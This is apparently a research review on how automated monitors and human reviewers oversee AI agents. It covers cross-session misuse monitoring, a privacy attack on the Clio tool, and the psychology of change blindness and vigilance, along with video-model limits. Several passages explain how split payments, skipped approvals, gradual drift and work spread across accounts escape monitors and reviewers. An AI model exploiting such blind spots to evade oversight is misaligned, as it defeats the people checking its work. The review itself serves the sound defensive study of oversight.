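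OpenAI and Anthropic now propose to monitor across sessions without their own staff reading the content. OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, keeps the records on the customer's infrastructure or in encrypted storage to which only the customer holds the keys. Automated systems look for patterns, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's system lets customers keep the records in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Its automated monitor analyses a rolling window of activity and sends any flags to the customer's staff for review.

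These arrangements restrict which people can read the records, but software still has to read the content to find a pattern in it. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that outsiders could not check OpenAI's privacy claim until the company published a technical paper. The announcements also don't make clear how far either system can compare records across customers. If a system cannot do this, an attacker can still spread a task among accounts at different organisations so that each monitor sees only part of it.

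Another approach is to remove private details before anyone examines the patterns. Clio removes identifying information from each conversation, groups similar conversations, summarises each group and checks the summaries for any remaining private details. The *Clio* paper reports an audit of 5,000 conversations that found no clusters with private data.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) challenge the idea that these layers of protection are enough. They attacked a local copy of the tool using invented medical conversations mixed with real chats on other subjects. Knowing only a target's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the target conversations, and their answers were almost always correct. The share fell when the tool processed more conversations.

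Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, questioned how feasible the attack would be in practice, and described further protections it was considering. It arranged a separate privacy audit when it opened the tool to three outside research institutions in 2026, and the auditors could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit assumed a less capable attacker than theirs, and they argue for methods with a mathematical privacy guarantee.

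Stronger privacy protection can remove evidence that a misuse monitor needs. Clio discards small clusters, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations, because a summary of a small group is more likely to expose an individual. A monitor that worked only from the remaining summaries would miss a campaign of 20 conversations if those conversations formed their own cluster.

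## How people divide continuous activity into events

A person checking the accounts agent's session for a split bill would have to connect three payments separated by long stretches of other work. How well people make such connections depends partly on how they divide up an activity as they watch it. Psychologists call this division event segmentation and have studied it since the 1970s.

### The button-press task

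The psychologist Darren Newtson introduced the standard method in 1973. Observers watch a video of an everyday activity and press a button whenever they judge that one meaningful unit has ended and another has begun. Each press marks an event boundary. For example, Sargent, Zacks and colleagues (2013) suggest in *Event segmentation ability uniquely predicts event memory* that an observer watching a supermarket checkout might press the button after the clerk scans and bags each item.

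No set of event boundaries is objectively correct, so researchers compare each observer with the group. *PTSD is associated with impaired event processing and memory for everyday events* uses a method that divides the video into one-second intervals and calculates the share of observers who marked a boundary in each. It then correlates each person's button presses with those shares and rescales the result to between 0 and 1 to account for some people pressing much more often than others.

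Observers generally agree well about where boundaries fall, and even better with their own earlier answers when they repeat the task, but the agreement is far from complete. Cutting (2019), in *Sequences in popular cinema generate inconsistent event segmentation*, used data from viewers who went through popular films frame by frame and marked the start of each new event. All the viewers of a film agreed that no new event began on 85% of shots and that one began on 8%, and they disagreed on the other 7%. So when at least one viewer marked a boundary, all the others marked it only about half the time.

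People tend to perceive boundaries between events where something changes. The review *Segmentation in the perception and memory of events* (Kurby and Zacks, 2008) lists changes in an actor's movements, in location, in the characters present, and in goals or causes.

People seem to divide activity into events without being asked to. The instruction to press a button might itself make them do so, so researchers have measured people's reactions before telling them about the task. Kurby and Zacks report that brain activity increased and pupils widened around the moments that the same people later marked as boundaries. Hard, Recchia and Tversky (2011), in *The Shape of Action*, turned films into slideshows with one image per second and let viewers advance at their own pace. Viewers looked longer at the images from boundaries, even when the slides were in scrambled order.

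### Events within events

Hard and colleagues use the example of making a bed to show that events nest, with coarse units containing finer ones. Making a bed consists of putting on the bottom sheet, putting on the top sheet and changing the pillowcases. Putting on the bottom sheet consists of spreading it, tucking in the corners and smoothing it out.

Researchers test whether small events group into larger ones by asking people to segment the same film at two levels, marking the largest meaningful units (coarse events) on one viewing and the smallest (fine events) on another. If the events do nest this way, each coarse boundary should fall close to a fine boundary, and slightly after it. Kurby and Zacks report both patterns. Some boundaries are also sharper than others, an idea that Khemlani, Harrison and Trafton (2015) trace to Newtson in *Episodes, events, and models*.

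### Event segmentation theory

The leading explanation is event segmentation theory, which Jeffrey Zacks and colleagues set out in 2007. It treats boundaries as a by-product of people's constant attempts to predict what will happen next:

1. The observer holds an event model in working memory. This is a representation of what is happening now, built from what the observer perceives and from general knowledge of similar activities.
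2. The observer uses the model to predict the next few moments.
3. The observer compares the predictions with what happens. As long as they match reasonably well, the model stays the same.
4. The activity changes, and prediction error rises sharply above its recent level.
5. The observer updates the model, using what is happening at that moment together with memory and general knowledge.
6. The observer experiences the update as the end of one event and the start of another.

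Sargent and colleagues apply the theory to the checkout. While the clerk is bagging groceries, the observer's model predicts that the clerk will put each item in the bag and reach for the next. These predictions are correct until the clerk bags the last item and turns to take payment. The prediction of another item then fails, so the observer forms a new model in which the customer pays.

In step 4, the error has to rise above its recent level, so the speed of a change matters as well as its size. *Dynamic prediction during perception of everyday events* (Eisenberg, Zacks and Flores, 2018) gives the example of a hot dog cooking over a fire. It warms steadily and predictably for the first few minutes, but then it browns quickly and it is hard to predict when it will burn.

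### What boundaries do to memory

After a boundary, people have more trouble recalling what came just before it. Sargent and colleagues cite experiments in which viewers had to remember a detail from five seconds earlier in a film. Viewers did worse if a boundary had occurred during those five seconds.

Boundaries also weaken the links between one event and the next. *Neural state changes during movie watching relate to episodic memory* (Henderson, Oetringer et al., 2025) describes earlier work in which people watched a film, then saw short clips from it and said what happened next. They generally did better when the clip came from the middle of an event than when it came just before a boundary and the answer lay in the next event.

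People remember the moments at event boundaries well. In *The cognitive representation of filmic event summaries*, Schwan and Garsoffky (2003) shortened films by keeping either the boundaries or the middle part of each event. Viewers recalled the boundary versions more coherently and comprehensively. According to Kurby and Zacks, viewers recalled whole films and films that kept their boundaries better than films without them, so the boundaries alone supported recall about as well as the whole film. However, the steps that different viewers of the boundary versions recalled overlapped only moderately.

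People who segment more like the group also tend to remember more. Sargent and colleagues found this in 208 adults aged 20 to 79, even after allowing for general abilities such as working memory and processing speed. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that segmenting more like the group improves memory.

### Remembering the order of steps

Memory for order matters when steps are harmful only in a certain sequence. *Event boundaries shape temporal organization of memory by resetting temporal context* (Pu, Kong and colleagues, 2022) reports four experiments on this kind of memory. Participants saw lists of 36 pictures of objects in coloured frames, where a change in frame colour marked a boundary. They then saw pairs of the pictures and judged which had appeared first.

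The differences in points are percentage points of accuracy, taken from the midpoints of the paper's 95% confidence intervals.

| Experiment | Participants | Pictures per event | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 6, or all 36 in one colour | 10 points better within events than across them |
| 2 | 27 | 4 | 22 points better within events than across them |
| 3 | 32 | 4 or 6 | Shorter events helped by 4 points within events and 10 across them, for pairs that came earlier in the shorter events |
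| 4 | 30 | 3 or 6 | Better within events than across them (4.7% of variance); pairs early in an event had an advantage of 3 points within events and 5 across them |

The first experiment's list with no colour changes provides a baseline. Compared with that list, boundaries raised people's accuracy at ordering pictures from the same event by 1 to 9 points and lowered it by 1 to 10 points for pictures from different events.

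Pictures further apart are usually easier to put in order. In the second experiment, accuracy for pairs that crossed an event boundary was about 10 points higher with three pictures between them than with one. Even so, it was about 12 points lower than for pairs in the same event with only one picture between them, so the boundary mattered more than the extra distance.

Pu and colleagues explain these results with a model in which people store each picture together with a mental context, represented as a list of features. The context drifts slowly between pictures, and at a boundary it also moves part of the way back towards its starting state:

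between boundaries: context = (1 − p) × previous context + p × random noise

at a boundary: context = (1 − λ) × drifted context + λ × first context

In the model, a person judges the order of two pictures by comparing each one's context with the context at the start of the list, and picks the picture whose context differs more as the later one. With λ = 0.2, each boundary moves the context a fifth of the way back to the start. The next picture then seems earlier than it was, so its order relative to pictures before the boundary is harder to judge. Order within the new event becomes easier to judge, because the context drifts away from its starting state faster when it is closer to that state. With p = 0.02, the model accounted for 64% of the variation in average accuracy across the experiments.

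### Disputes about what causes a boundary

Prediction error arises only after a prediction has failed, but some researchers think people also update their event models earlier, when they become unsure what will happen next. At the checkout, an observer who sees the clerk pick up the last item might start to form a new model before the clerk turns to take payment. *Modeling human activity comprehension at human scale* (2024) describes updating from error as reactive and updating from uncertainty as proactive.

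In *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms in the human brain* (2026), Nguyen, Etzel and colleagues, including Zacks, compared computer models of the two mechanisms. One model looked for a new event when the scene differed too much from its prediction. The other made 32 slightly different predictions and looked for a new event when those predictions differed too much from one another. The researchers compared the models' event boundaries with those that 30 people marked in four videos of everyday activities.

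Each model helped to predict the human boundaries even when the analysis controlled for the other, and the link with uncertainty was stronger. Together they explained about 20% of the variation in where people marked boundaries. The most any model could explain is about 36%, because people are inconsistent, so the two covered just over half of that. *Dynamic data visualizations as events* (2025), however, cites work in which sudden spikes in error predicted boundaries better than sustained high uncertainty did. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Nguyen and colleagues tested moments when uncertainty crossed a threshold rather than long periods of high uncertainty.

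*Prediction error is out of context* (Güler, Serin and Günseli, 2025) raises a more basic challenge by arguing that boundaries in memory come from moving between stable contexts, such as a run of toys followed by a run of flowers, and that prediction error is not the main cause. In the first experiment, a single odd item interrupted the series every six items, which should cause a prediction error without starting a new stable context. Memory for order was 68% accurate within events and 64% across them, a difference with only weak statistical support. In the second experiment, each new task rule and reward lasted for about six items, and accuracy was 70% within events and 58% across them.

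In their fourth experiment, half the blocks included a counter that showed how many items remained before the next change, so the change should have caused little prediction error. Accuracy was 68% within events and 56% across them with the counter, and 67% and 56% without it. Boundaries therefore affected memory about as much when people were warned of them as when they were not. However, changes always came after five, six or seven items, so participants without the counter could partly anticipate them too.

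Güler and colleagues conclude that prediction error is not enough to segment memory without stable contexts, but their third experiment gives this mixed support. When the same people saw both kinds of series, the odd items produced a clear difference in order memory (64% against 57%) but did not affect how far apart the items seemed.

People can also segment activity inconsistently when the changes on screen are obvious. In the films that Cutting studied, viewers marked 85% of the changes of location, character or time between ordinary scenes. They marked only 44% within sequences, which are runs of short scenes that repeat the same kind of change over a continuous soundtrack, such as a chase that cuts between pursuer and pursued. In montages, where each part is a single shot, they marked 15%.

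Cutting considers these results consistent with event segmentation theory, because music and short shots may reduce prediction error at each change. That is plausible, but the study didn't measure prediction error. It did show that people often treat a repeated series of changes as part of one event.

Some of the effects on memory have also been hard to reproduce. In *Shared and distinct cognitive processes across multiple virtual navigation tasks*, Chandreswaran, Stawarczyk and colleagues (2026) gave 24 participants four tasks involving event boundaries.

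| Task | Effects of boundaries |
|---|---|
| Pictures with tones that switched from one ear to the other | Better memory for the tone that went with a picture just after a boundary; no significant effect on order or perceived distance |
| Film *Birdman* | Worse memory for order across boundaries, by 7 to 23 points |
| Film *Sherlock* | No effect on order |
| Virtual bus route, with turns as boundaries | No significant effect on memory for places along the route |

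With so few participants, failing to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none. In the task with tones, order memory was about 3 points better within events than across them, but the confidence interval ran from 2 points worse to 8 points better. The top of that range overlaps with the result of Pu and colleagues' first experiment. The *Sherlock* result is still a reason not to assume that every boundary disrupts memory for order.

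### What the theory predicts for distributed harm

None of these experiments asked people to look for harm, so what follows is a prediction from the theory and the memory results.

Suppose a person watches the accounts agent pay suppliers. The observer's event model predicts more supplier payments, and each payment of $3,100 fits that prediction. The second payment takes the total for the bill past the approval limit, but this causes no prediction error unless the observer is tracking the bill. The observer therefore has no reason to update the model or watch more closely. The same should hold if uncertainty, rather than prediction error, triggers updating, because the observer remains confident about what comes next during routine payments.

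A surprising event can also be harmless. If the payment program crashed and the agent restarted it, the observer would probably notice the interruption, even though it did no damage.

In the original example, the agent does other tasks between payments, so each payment probably belongs to a different event and the third should be a weak reminder of the first. This part of the prediction depends less on the dispute over causes, since Güler and colleagues also found poorer memory for order across boundaries. It also applies to rules about order, so someone checking whether an agent looked up a distance before booking a flight should make more mistakes if the two steps fall in different events.

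If the three payments came one after another, the observer should find them easier to connect, though no single payment would be more surprising. So people should miss a split bill more often when other tasks separate the payments, even if the time between payments is the same.

Smaller events can nest within larger ones, which complicates this prediction. Each payment may be a separate event at a fine grain, but all three may also belong to one coarser event, such as a morning's work on supplier accounts. Telling observers to follow each bill from start to finish might help them connect payments they would otherwise remember separately.

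Gradual drift is a different problem. In the simulated investment fund described earlier, an observer who updates the event model after each trade would come to expect the fund's latest holdings. Each new trade would then differ only slightly from what the observer expected, even if the portfolio had moved far from the original instruction. Experiments on slow changes that people fail to notice are more directly relevant to this problem.

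The prediction is strongest for a person who watches an agent live and relies on memory. Poor recall matters less for an auditor with a written record, who can search for earlier payments to the same supplier but still needs a reason to do so.

Researchers could test the prediction by showing people sessions with the same three payments at the same intervals. In half the sessions the agent would change tasks between payments, and in the other half it would continue with similar work. Each version would need a harmless counterpart in which the payments settle three separate invoices, with the invoice numbers visible in both. If the prediction is right, observers' informedness should be lower when the agent changes tasks.

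## What attentive people miss in slow, reordered or incomplete sequences

People can overlook large changes, reversed steps and missing actions even when they watch closely. Psychologists have studied these failures with videos of furniture, football and household chores rather than records of AI agents. Viewers usually had to report a change or a missing moment, and seldom had to recognise a harmful plan. The results are therefore a better guide to what people overlook than to how often someone reviewing AI agents would overlook it.

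### Gradual change

Slow change blindness is the failure to notice a large change that happens gradually in full view. Frey and Whitney (2026), in *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, studied it in three online experiments using a cartoon living room in which a large couch slowly changed colour for up to 40 seconds. Each person watched once, for a random length of time, without knowing that the colour could change. Their combined answers showed how people's judgements developed over the 40 seconds.

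In one of these experiments, 43 of 198 people (22%) said they had noticed a change. While the couch was still on screen, everyone also picked its current colour on a 360-degree colour wheel, and their choices were on average 18 degrees behind the true colour. The choices of people who had watched for the full 40 seconds best matched the couch's colour about 27 seconds earlier.

Frey and Whitney attribute this to serial dependence, in which what a person sees now is pulled towards similar things they saw a moment ago. In a simplified example, suppose perception moves only halfway from the last perceived colour to the true one. When the couch's colour changes from 0 to 10 degrees, the observer sees 5. At 20 degrees the observer sees 12.5, and at 30 degrees, 21.25. The error grows from 5 to 7.5 to 8.75 degrees, and each change the observer sees is smaller than the real one.

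In the experiments, the error in the colour people reported grew as the colour moved further from its starting point. A fixed lag in perception could also make people report an old colour, but a constant five-second lag would produce the same error after 15 seconds as after 40.

The growing error could still come from averaging, because someone who reported the average of all the colours so far would be wrong by half the total change, which also grows. To test for this, Frey and Whitney left the couch on screen during the question, so that people only had to report what was in front of them, but the error remained.

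In the last experiment, the couch suddenly turned into a boat of the same colour when the question appeared. Serial dependence is weaker between different objects, so the error should shrink, and it did.

| Experiment | People | On screen during the question | Average error | Extra error per degree of colour change | Noticed a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 197 | Couch already gone | 14.0° | 0.32° | Not asked |
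| 1B | 12, over 1,924 trials | Couch already gone | 3.2° | 0.21° | Not asked |
| 2 | 198 | Couch | 18.1° | 0.65° | 22% |
| 3 | 185 | Boat | 5.6° | 0.16°, not significant | 53% |

Experiment 1B used a different colour scale, so its errors are not directly comparable with the others. Its participants did many trials and knew the colour would change, but their answers were still biased towards the past. The 53% in the last row is hard to interpret because some people may have been reporting the change from couch to boat.

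The case for serial dependence is weaker for the people in Experiment 2 who noticed nothing. Their answers moved by only 0.18 degrees for each degree of real change, which was not reliably different from zero. They might just have remembered the couch's first colour. The boat test doesn't fully exclude this, since that memory might not affect judgements about a boat.

Closer attention may not help. Frey and Whitney cite research in which greater attention increased serial dependence, and they suggest that their observers missed the change because they were paying attention. They did not vary attention themselves, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

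People may miss a slow change even if they compare the present with what they remember. *Memory representations during slow change blindness* (Frey, Koenig and colleagues, 2024) tested what people remember after a 20-second video in which a large area changes colour. The area was covered as soon as the video ended, and participants then judged whether an image matched what had just been there. Those who missed the change seemed to have a precise memory of the recent colour, which new images easily disrupted, and a more durable memory that was too vague to distinguish the stages of the change, so comparing the two would not have revealed much.

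People can miss slow changes even when told to look for changes. Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024), in *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli*, gave viewers this instruction and showed them videos that each contained one slow change and one to three quick ones. Viewers kept missing slow changes in later videos, even though the researchers asked after every video what they had noticed. An earlier study cited in the paper found that people improved over successive trials, so practice may help in some conditions.

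The same colours were easy to tell apart when they alternated abruptly. Similarly, gradual drift in the simulated investment fund should be easier to see if a reviewer compares the current portfolio with the original one instead of with yesterday's. The reviewer would also have an advantage over someone watching a couch change colour, because a portfolio report gives exact figures. However, the reviewer would still need to know which figures to compare, and the colour experiments do not address that problem.

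### Steps in the wrong order

Some harm depends on order, as when an agent books a flight before making a required distance check. People are poor at noticing such reversals in films of everyday activities. Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Affects the Way We Perceive Movies* describes an example from Vanderbilt University research in which an actor uses a screwdriver before picking it up. Viewers found the reversal very hard to detect, although they could see each shot clearly.

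Hymel, Levin and Baker (2016), in *Default processing of event sequences*, measured how much it helps to look for misordered actions. Viewers who were not looking for them almost never noticed them. Viewers who were looking did better, but could not detect them consistently, and their performance became very poor when they had to do a second task at the same time.

Viewers were better at detecting a misordered action when the video ended immediately after it. This suggests that they had some of the information they needed but lost it, or stopped considering it, as the activity continued. Hymel and colleagues conclude that people perceive the individual actions well but do not routinely check their order unless the task requires it.

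In a Vanderbilt thesis, *The Influence of Sequence Reversal on Event Perception*, Ding (2022) looked for effects of reversals that viewers might not be able to report. Reversals made it harder for viewers to remember where the current event belonged in the sequence, but this effect disappeared when they were also marking event boundaries and happened to detect the reversals. Viewers did not take in more visual detail at a reversal or mark more event boundaries in videos that contained one.

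The result for boundaries is unexpected under event segmentation theory, because an action that comes before its own preparation should be surprising. But if people do not compare the action with the expected order, it may not surprise them enough to prompt an update.

People may also perceive the wrong order. In *Human Vision Reconstructs Time to Satisfy Causal Constraints* (2022), adults watched simple sequences of three events in the order A, C, B, in which B seemed to cause C. They typically remembered the order as A, B, C. When they judged the time of each event, they placed the apparent cause too early and the apparent effect too late. They made these mistakes even when they paid full attention and watched repeatedly, so replaying a recording may not correct them.

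Viewers in these experiments could work out the correct order from ordinary knowledge. That knowledge wouldn't reveal a company's rule that a distance check must come before a booking, because the booking works equally well either way, so a reviewer who doesn't know the rule has no reason to find the reversal odd. A reviewer who knows the rule can check the order using the times in a written record, which are far more reliable than an impression from video. Even so, Hymel and colleagues' results suggest giving the reviewer a specific instruction, such as "for each booking, find the earlier check for the same two cities", and having them stop at each booking to do it.

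### Actions that viewers never saw

A required step can also be missing. The accounts agent might ask a manager to approve a $9,300 payment and then pay it without waiting for an answer. A reviewer who sees the request and the payment might assume that the manager approved it.

People make a similar mistake with video, called event completion, in which they tend to believe they saw a missing action because what followed implied it. Papenmeier, Brockhoff and Huff (2019), in *Filling the gap despite full attention*, tested this with clips from a football match. Each clip showed a player about to kick or throw the ball, then cut to a wider view. In half the clips, the researchers removed the last four frames (0.16 seconds) before the cut, including the moment when the player touched or released the ball. They told viewers exactly which moment might be missing and asked whether it was there.

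One group of viewers saw the expected result in the wider view, such as the ball flying across the field. Another group saw something unrelated, such as players preparing for a free kick. In the first experiment, with 64 students, people who saw the expected result more often reported a contact that was not in the clip. The difference was about 0.85 standard deviations (calculated here from the paper's test statistics), whether viewers answered immediately or waited until the end. The two groups were about equally good at reporting contacts that were in the clip.

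The viewers' confidence gave little indication of their mistakes. They were less confident overall when the clip continued with the expected result, but not especially unsure when the contact was missing.

Papenmeier and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out when people fill the gap, replacing the wider view with a white screen in half the clips. If viewers had filled the gap by predicting what came next, they should have made the same mistake before a white screen. They did not, so the mistake seems to depend on viewers inferring backwards from the result. The effect also appeared in a third experiment that mixed the two kinds of ending for each viewer, so people had probably not just learned to expect one kind.

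Experience may do little to stop people filling in missing moments. Brockhoff, Huff and colleagues (2016), in *Seeing the unseen?*, compared elite football referees, players and novices on a task of this kind, and all three groups did so. Papenmeier and colleagues recommend hiding the result of an action, for instance with a white screen, when someone reviews a disputed moment on video. For the payment, this would mean asking a reviewer whether the manager had approved it, and only then showing that the agent had paid.

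The moments missing from the football clips were very short, and a longer gap may be more obvious. In a fourth experiment, viewers marked event boundaries. When the researchers removed nine frames instead of four, seeing the expected result no longer made viewers treat the two parts of the clip as a more continuous event. But the researchers did not ask whether the contact was missing, so this is only indirect evidence of when people would notice.

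Şimşek, Aydın and Huff (2024) found false memories after much longer omissions in *How does it end?* They cut eight videos of everyday activities, such as making breakfast or cleaning a room, into summaries averaging a little over a minute. Some summaries used eight-second shots around event boundaries, and others used shots from the middle of events. Half also included the end of the whole activity, such as the person leaving the kitchen with a full tray. Viewers then saw four-second clips and said whether each had been in the summary.

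In the first experiment, with 137 people, viewers of boundary summaries falsely recognised more clips when they had also seen the end of the activity. Seeing the ending made no such difference for viewers of summaries made from the middle of events. The evidence for this interaction was modest (p = 0.038), and neither the ending nor the type of summary had a significant effect on its own.

The two types of summary were also tested with different kinds of false clip, which weakens the comparison between them. The false clips for boundary summaries came from the middle of events, while those for the other summaries came from boundaries. People may have found some clips easier to reject only because they were more distinctive. The effect of the ending within boundary summaries is more convincing, since the false clips were of the same type with and without it.

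In a second experiment, with 88 people, viewers falsely recognised more clips after summaries that showed how events ended than after summaries that showed how they began. This fits the idea that people infer earlier actions from their results.

Şimşek and colleagues' result is relevant to a reviewer who sees only excerpts of an agent's work. An excerpt that ends with "invoice settled" could give the reviewer the impression that the agent completed every normal step, including approval. A reviewer who has to point to the approval in the record can't rely on that impression.

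### Which gaps people notice

People do notice some gaps. In an early experiment by Newtson and Engquist, described by Papenmeier and colleagues, viewers tried to detect deletions of different lengths in short films. They detected longer deletions more often than shorter ones at event boundaries, but detected few deletions of any length within events. Kosie and Baldwin (2019), in *Attentional profiles linked to event segmentation are robust to missing information*, report that viewers in this work also noticed deletions faster at boundaries.

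This would make it easier for a reviewer to notice a missing step where one activity changes to another than in the middle of a familiar routine. Split payments are hard to catch this way because they are part of a routine and may have no missing step.

Very small disturbances show the opposite pattern and are harder to notice at the boundary between two parts of an action. Sun and McDougle (2025), in *Dissociating low-level visual features from high-level event structure in action segmentation*, showed people still images from short actions such as a golf swing and asked whether the last image differed from the one before it. Accuracy was 57.6% at a boundary, compared with 70.8% before it and 77.9% after it. People were also worse at noticing a pause of less than a tenth of a second when it came at a boundary.

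The two sets of findings may be compatible. A long deletion at a boundary can leave the viewer in the middle of a different activity, while Sun and McDougle's changes moved the action forward by only two video frames. Viewers may be updating their model at the boundary and so miss a slight change, but still notice a missing step. This explanation is tentative because no single experiment here compared both kinds of disturbance.

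The direction of a jump also affects how often people notice it. Upadhyayula and Henderson (2023), in *Spatiotemporal jump detection during continuous film viewing*, used silent clips from *1917*, a war film without visible cuts. The clips sometimes jumped forwards or backwards by half a second or a second while the viewer's eyes were moving. Viewers had been told to press a button whenever they noticed a jump. They detected 77% of the backward jumps and 67% of the forward jumps, and reported a jump in 0.2% of the control cases, which had none.

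Viewers noticed fewer jumps ahead, which skip part of the action, than jumps back, which repeat part of it. Upadhyayula and Henderson think this is because the film still moves in the expected direction after a jump ahead. The jumps in their study happened during eye movements, when vision is partly suppressed, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary gaps in a recording.

People can miss a gap and still understand the activity. Kosie and Baldwin showed 124 students self-paced slideshows of everyday activities such as making coffee and repotting a plant. Some slideshows had two images per second of the original video, and others had one.

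Viewers recalled 50% of the actions from the full slideshows and 44% from the reduced ones, a difference that was not significant. They spent about 17% longer on each image in the reduced slideshows, but tended to look longer at the same images in both versions (correlation 0.72). Viewers who looked longer also recalled more.

This is good evidence that people can follow an ordinary activity from incomplete information, but much weaker evidence that they could notice that a check was missing. Kosie and Baldwin removed every second image, so the gaps were short and evenly spaced, and most actions still appeared in the remaining images. They did not remove a whole action and ask viewers to identify it. A viewer could follow what happened in a payment and still be wrong about whether anyone approved it.

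### Long shifts and rare targets

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, but a person may spend a whole day reviewing AI agents' actions. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace research on long periods of watching to Mackworth's laboratory studies in the 1940s, in which people became less likely to detect brief targets the longer they watched. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% during 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

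Network security analysts watch a console for signs of an attack, which is probably closer to reviewing an agent's record. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* reports that performance in laboratory vigilance tasks typically starts to decline within 15 minutes, and can start within 8 when the task is particularly demanding.

A person who detects fewer targets may have become worse at recognising them, or may want stronger evidence before responding. If the person wants stronger evidence, the false alarm rate should fall along with the catch rate. If the catch rate falls while false alarms stay the same or rise, the person has become worse at telling harmful and harmless cases apart. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes research that attributes much of the decline in detections to people demanding stronger evidence, partly because they lose motivation. An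 organisation would therefore need to record its reviewers' false alarms as well as their misses to tell which explanation applies.

It is less clear how serious the decline is in real work. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counted 608 studies on the subject in a medical database but found only four in real workplaces. Two of the four studied radar operators. One found a decline after 30 minutes in operators searching for submarines and after 45 minutes in those searching for aircraft, but it gave few details of its methods. The other, with 16 operators, found no decline. So there is some reason to keep reviewing sessions short, but the laboratory figures may overstate the benefit.

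The rarity of the target has a clearer effect, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the effect in trained airport screeners and radiologists, and in drivers looking for hazards. It describes the effect as hard to reduce. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) states that targets occur in well under 1% of cases in real airport and cancer screening, so they are even rarer there than in the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues.

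One explanation for why people miss rare targets is that they become more inclined to answer that there is none. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes instead that their attention drifts from the task more often. Changing how much evidence reviewers require before reporting a target might help with the first problem, but it would not help reviewers who are thinking about something else.

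An automated monitor can make harmful cases less rare for the human reviewer by passing on only the trajectories it flags, but they may still be rare enough for the reviewer to miss many of them. Suppose 100 of 100,000 trajectories are harmful, and the monitor flags 80% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. The reviewer then receives 80 harmful trajectories and 4,995 harmless ones, so only about 1.6% are harmful. If the reviewer missed 30% of the harmful ones, as people did in the image search when 1% of images contained a target, the monitor and reviewer together would catch 56 of the original 100. With the 7% miss rate people had when half the images contained a target, they would catch about 74.

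## How well AI systems follow long video

A company could have an AI model watch recordings of its agents' screens, either to replace human reviewers or to choose which recordings they see. The model would not get bored, but it usually receives only a small part of a long recording.

### From a recording to tokens

A video model typically receives a recording as a series of still frames. Software picks the frames, often at equal intervals, and converts each into tokens, which the model processes together with the text of the question. The model can process only a limited number of tokens, so a longer recording means fewer frames per minute, less detail in each frame, or both.

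Suppose a company records the accounts agent's screen for eight hours and samples 512 evenly spaced frames, or one every 56 seconds. If a payment form is on screen for five seconds, the chance that it appears in the sample is 5/56, or about 9%. If a bill is split into three such payments made at unrelated times, the chance that all three appear is about 0.07%.

| Frames in eight hours | Time between frames | Chance of showing one five-second act | Chance of showing all three | Tokens |
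|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 56 seconds | 9% | 0.07% | about 66,000 |
| 2,048 | 14 seconds | 36% | 4.5% | about 262,000 |
| 5,760 | 5 seconds | 100% | 100% | about 737,000 |

The token figures assume 128 tokens per frame, the cap *Video-HolmesV2* (2026) used to fit long videos into one model. The middle row uses the most frames that Seo and Kim (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, in *Natural-Language Temporal Grounding in Hour-Long Videos is a Search Problem*.

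Missing the payment form may not matter if a later frame shows all three payments on one page of the supplier's payment history. The company could also save a screenshot after each of the agent's actions instead of sampling by time. An agent that acts every ten seconds would produce 2,880 screenshots in eight hours, or about 369,000 tokens at 128 tokens per screenshot.

However, 128 tokens may be too few to make an invoice number legible. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared using sharper frames with using extra frames on a range of video benchmarks. Sharper frames helped clearly more on eleven benchmarks and extra frames on three, with little difference on the rest. Sharper frames helped with small details, such as those on slides, and a screen full of invoices is probably more like a slide than a film.

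More frames help with many long videos. When Song and colleagues raised the number of frames from 32 to as many as 600, scores rose by five percentage points or more on 18 of 30 benchmarks whose videos averaged at least five minutes. But the gains can shrink quickly. In *Video-HolmesV2*, going from 64 to 128 frames added 1.1 points, and going from 192 to 256 added 0.5. Accuracy also fell almost steadily for all the models in that test as videos got longer.

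### Questions that models can answer without watching

A high score on a video benchmark doesn't always mean the model followed the video. Song and colleagues tried a series of shortcuts on 115 multiple-choice benchmarks. They counted a shortcut as sufficient if its score was within five percentage points of a reference model's score with the video.

| What the models received | Benchmarks where this was enough |
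|---|---|
| Only the answer options | 17 |
| The options and the question | 13 more |
| Other questions from the benchmark, with their answers | 5 more |
| One frame, or written captions of the frames | 27 more |
| Shuffled frames, or a tenth of the video | 15 more |
| None of these was enough | 38 |

Models typically kept 96% of their accuracy when the video frames were shuffled, across the 51 benchmarks with complete results for this test. A good score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model could tell the order of events, such as whether an agent checked a distance before or after booking a flight.

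Lucky guesses can also inflate scores. *Video-MME-v2* (2026) reduces their effect by scoring questions in groups of four. In groups that test a single skill, the score is the square of the share of correct answers, so two out of four scores 25%. In groups that follow a chain of reasoning, correct answers after the first mistake don't count. The videos average about ten minutes. Human experts scored 90.7, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.4. The gap would look smaller if questions were scored individually, since a model that always got three out of four in the first kind of group would score only 56. Gemini 3 Pro is from 2025, and newer models may do better.

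Song and colleagues used their shortcuts to select 840 hard questions. When all models received the same frames, Claude Opus 5 beat every open-source model by more than 37 points, and tools for working through the video added about 20 more points. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to open models, because the researchers used small open models to filter out easy questions.

### Finding one moment

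Seo and Kim gave models a description of an event and asked when it happened. The videos averaged 76 minutes, and the typical event lasted nine seconds. The score is the length of the overlap between the model's answer and the true interval, divided by the total time the two cover. If an event runs from second 0 to second 9 and the model answers 3 to 12, the two overlap for six of the twelve seconds they cover, so the score is 0.5.

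| System | Average score on short clips | Average score on long videos |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.579 | 0.110 |
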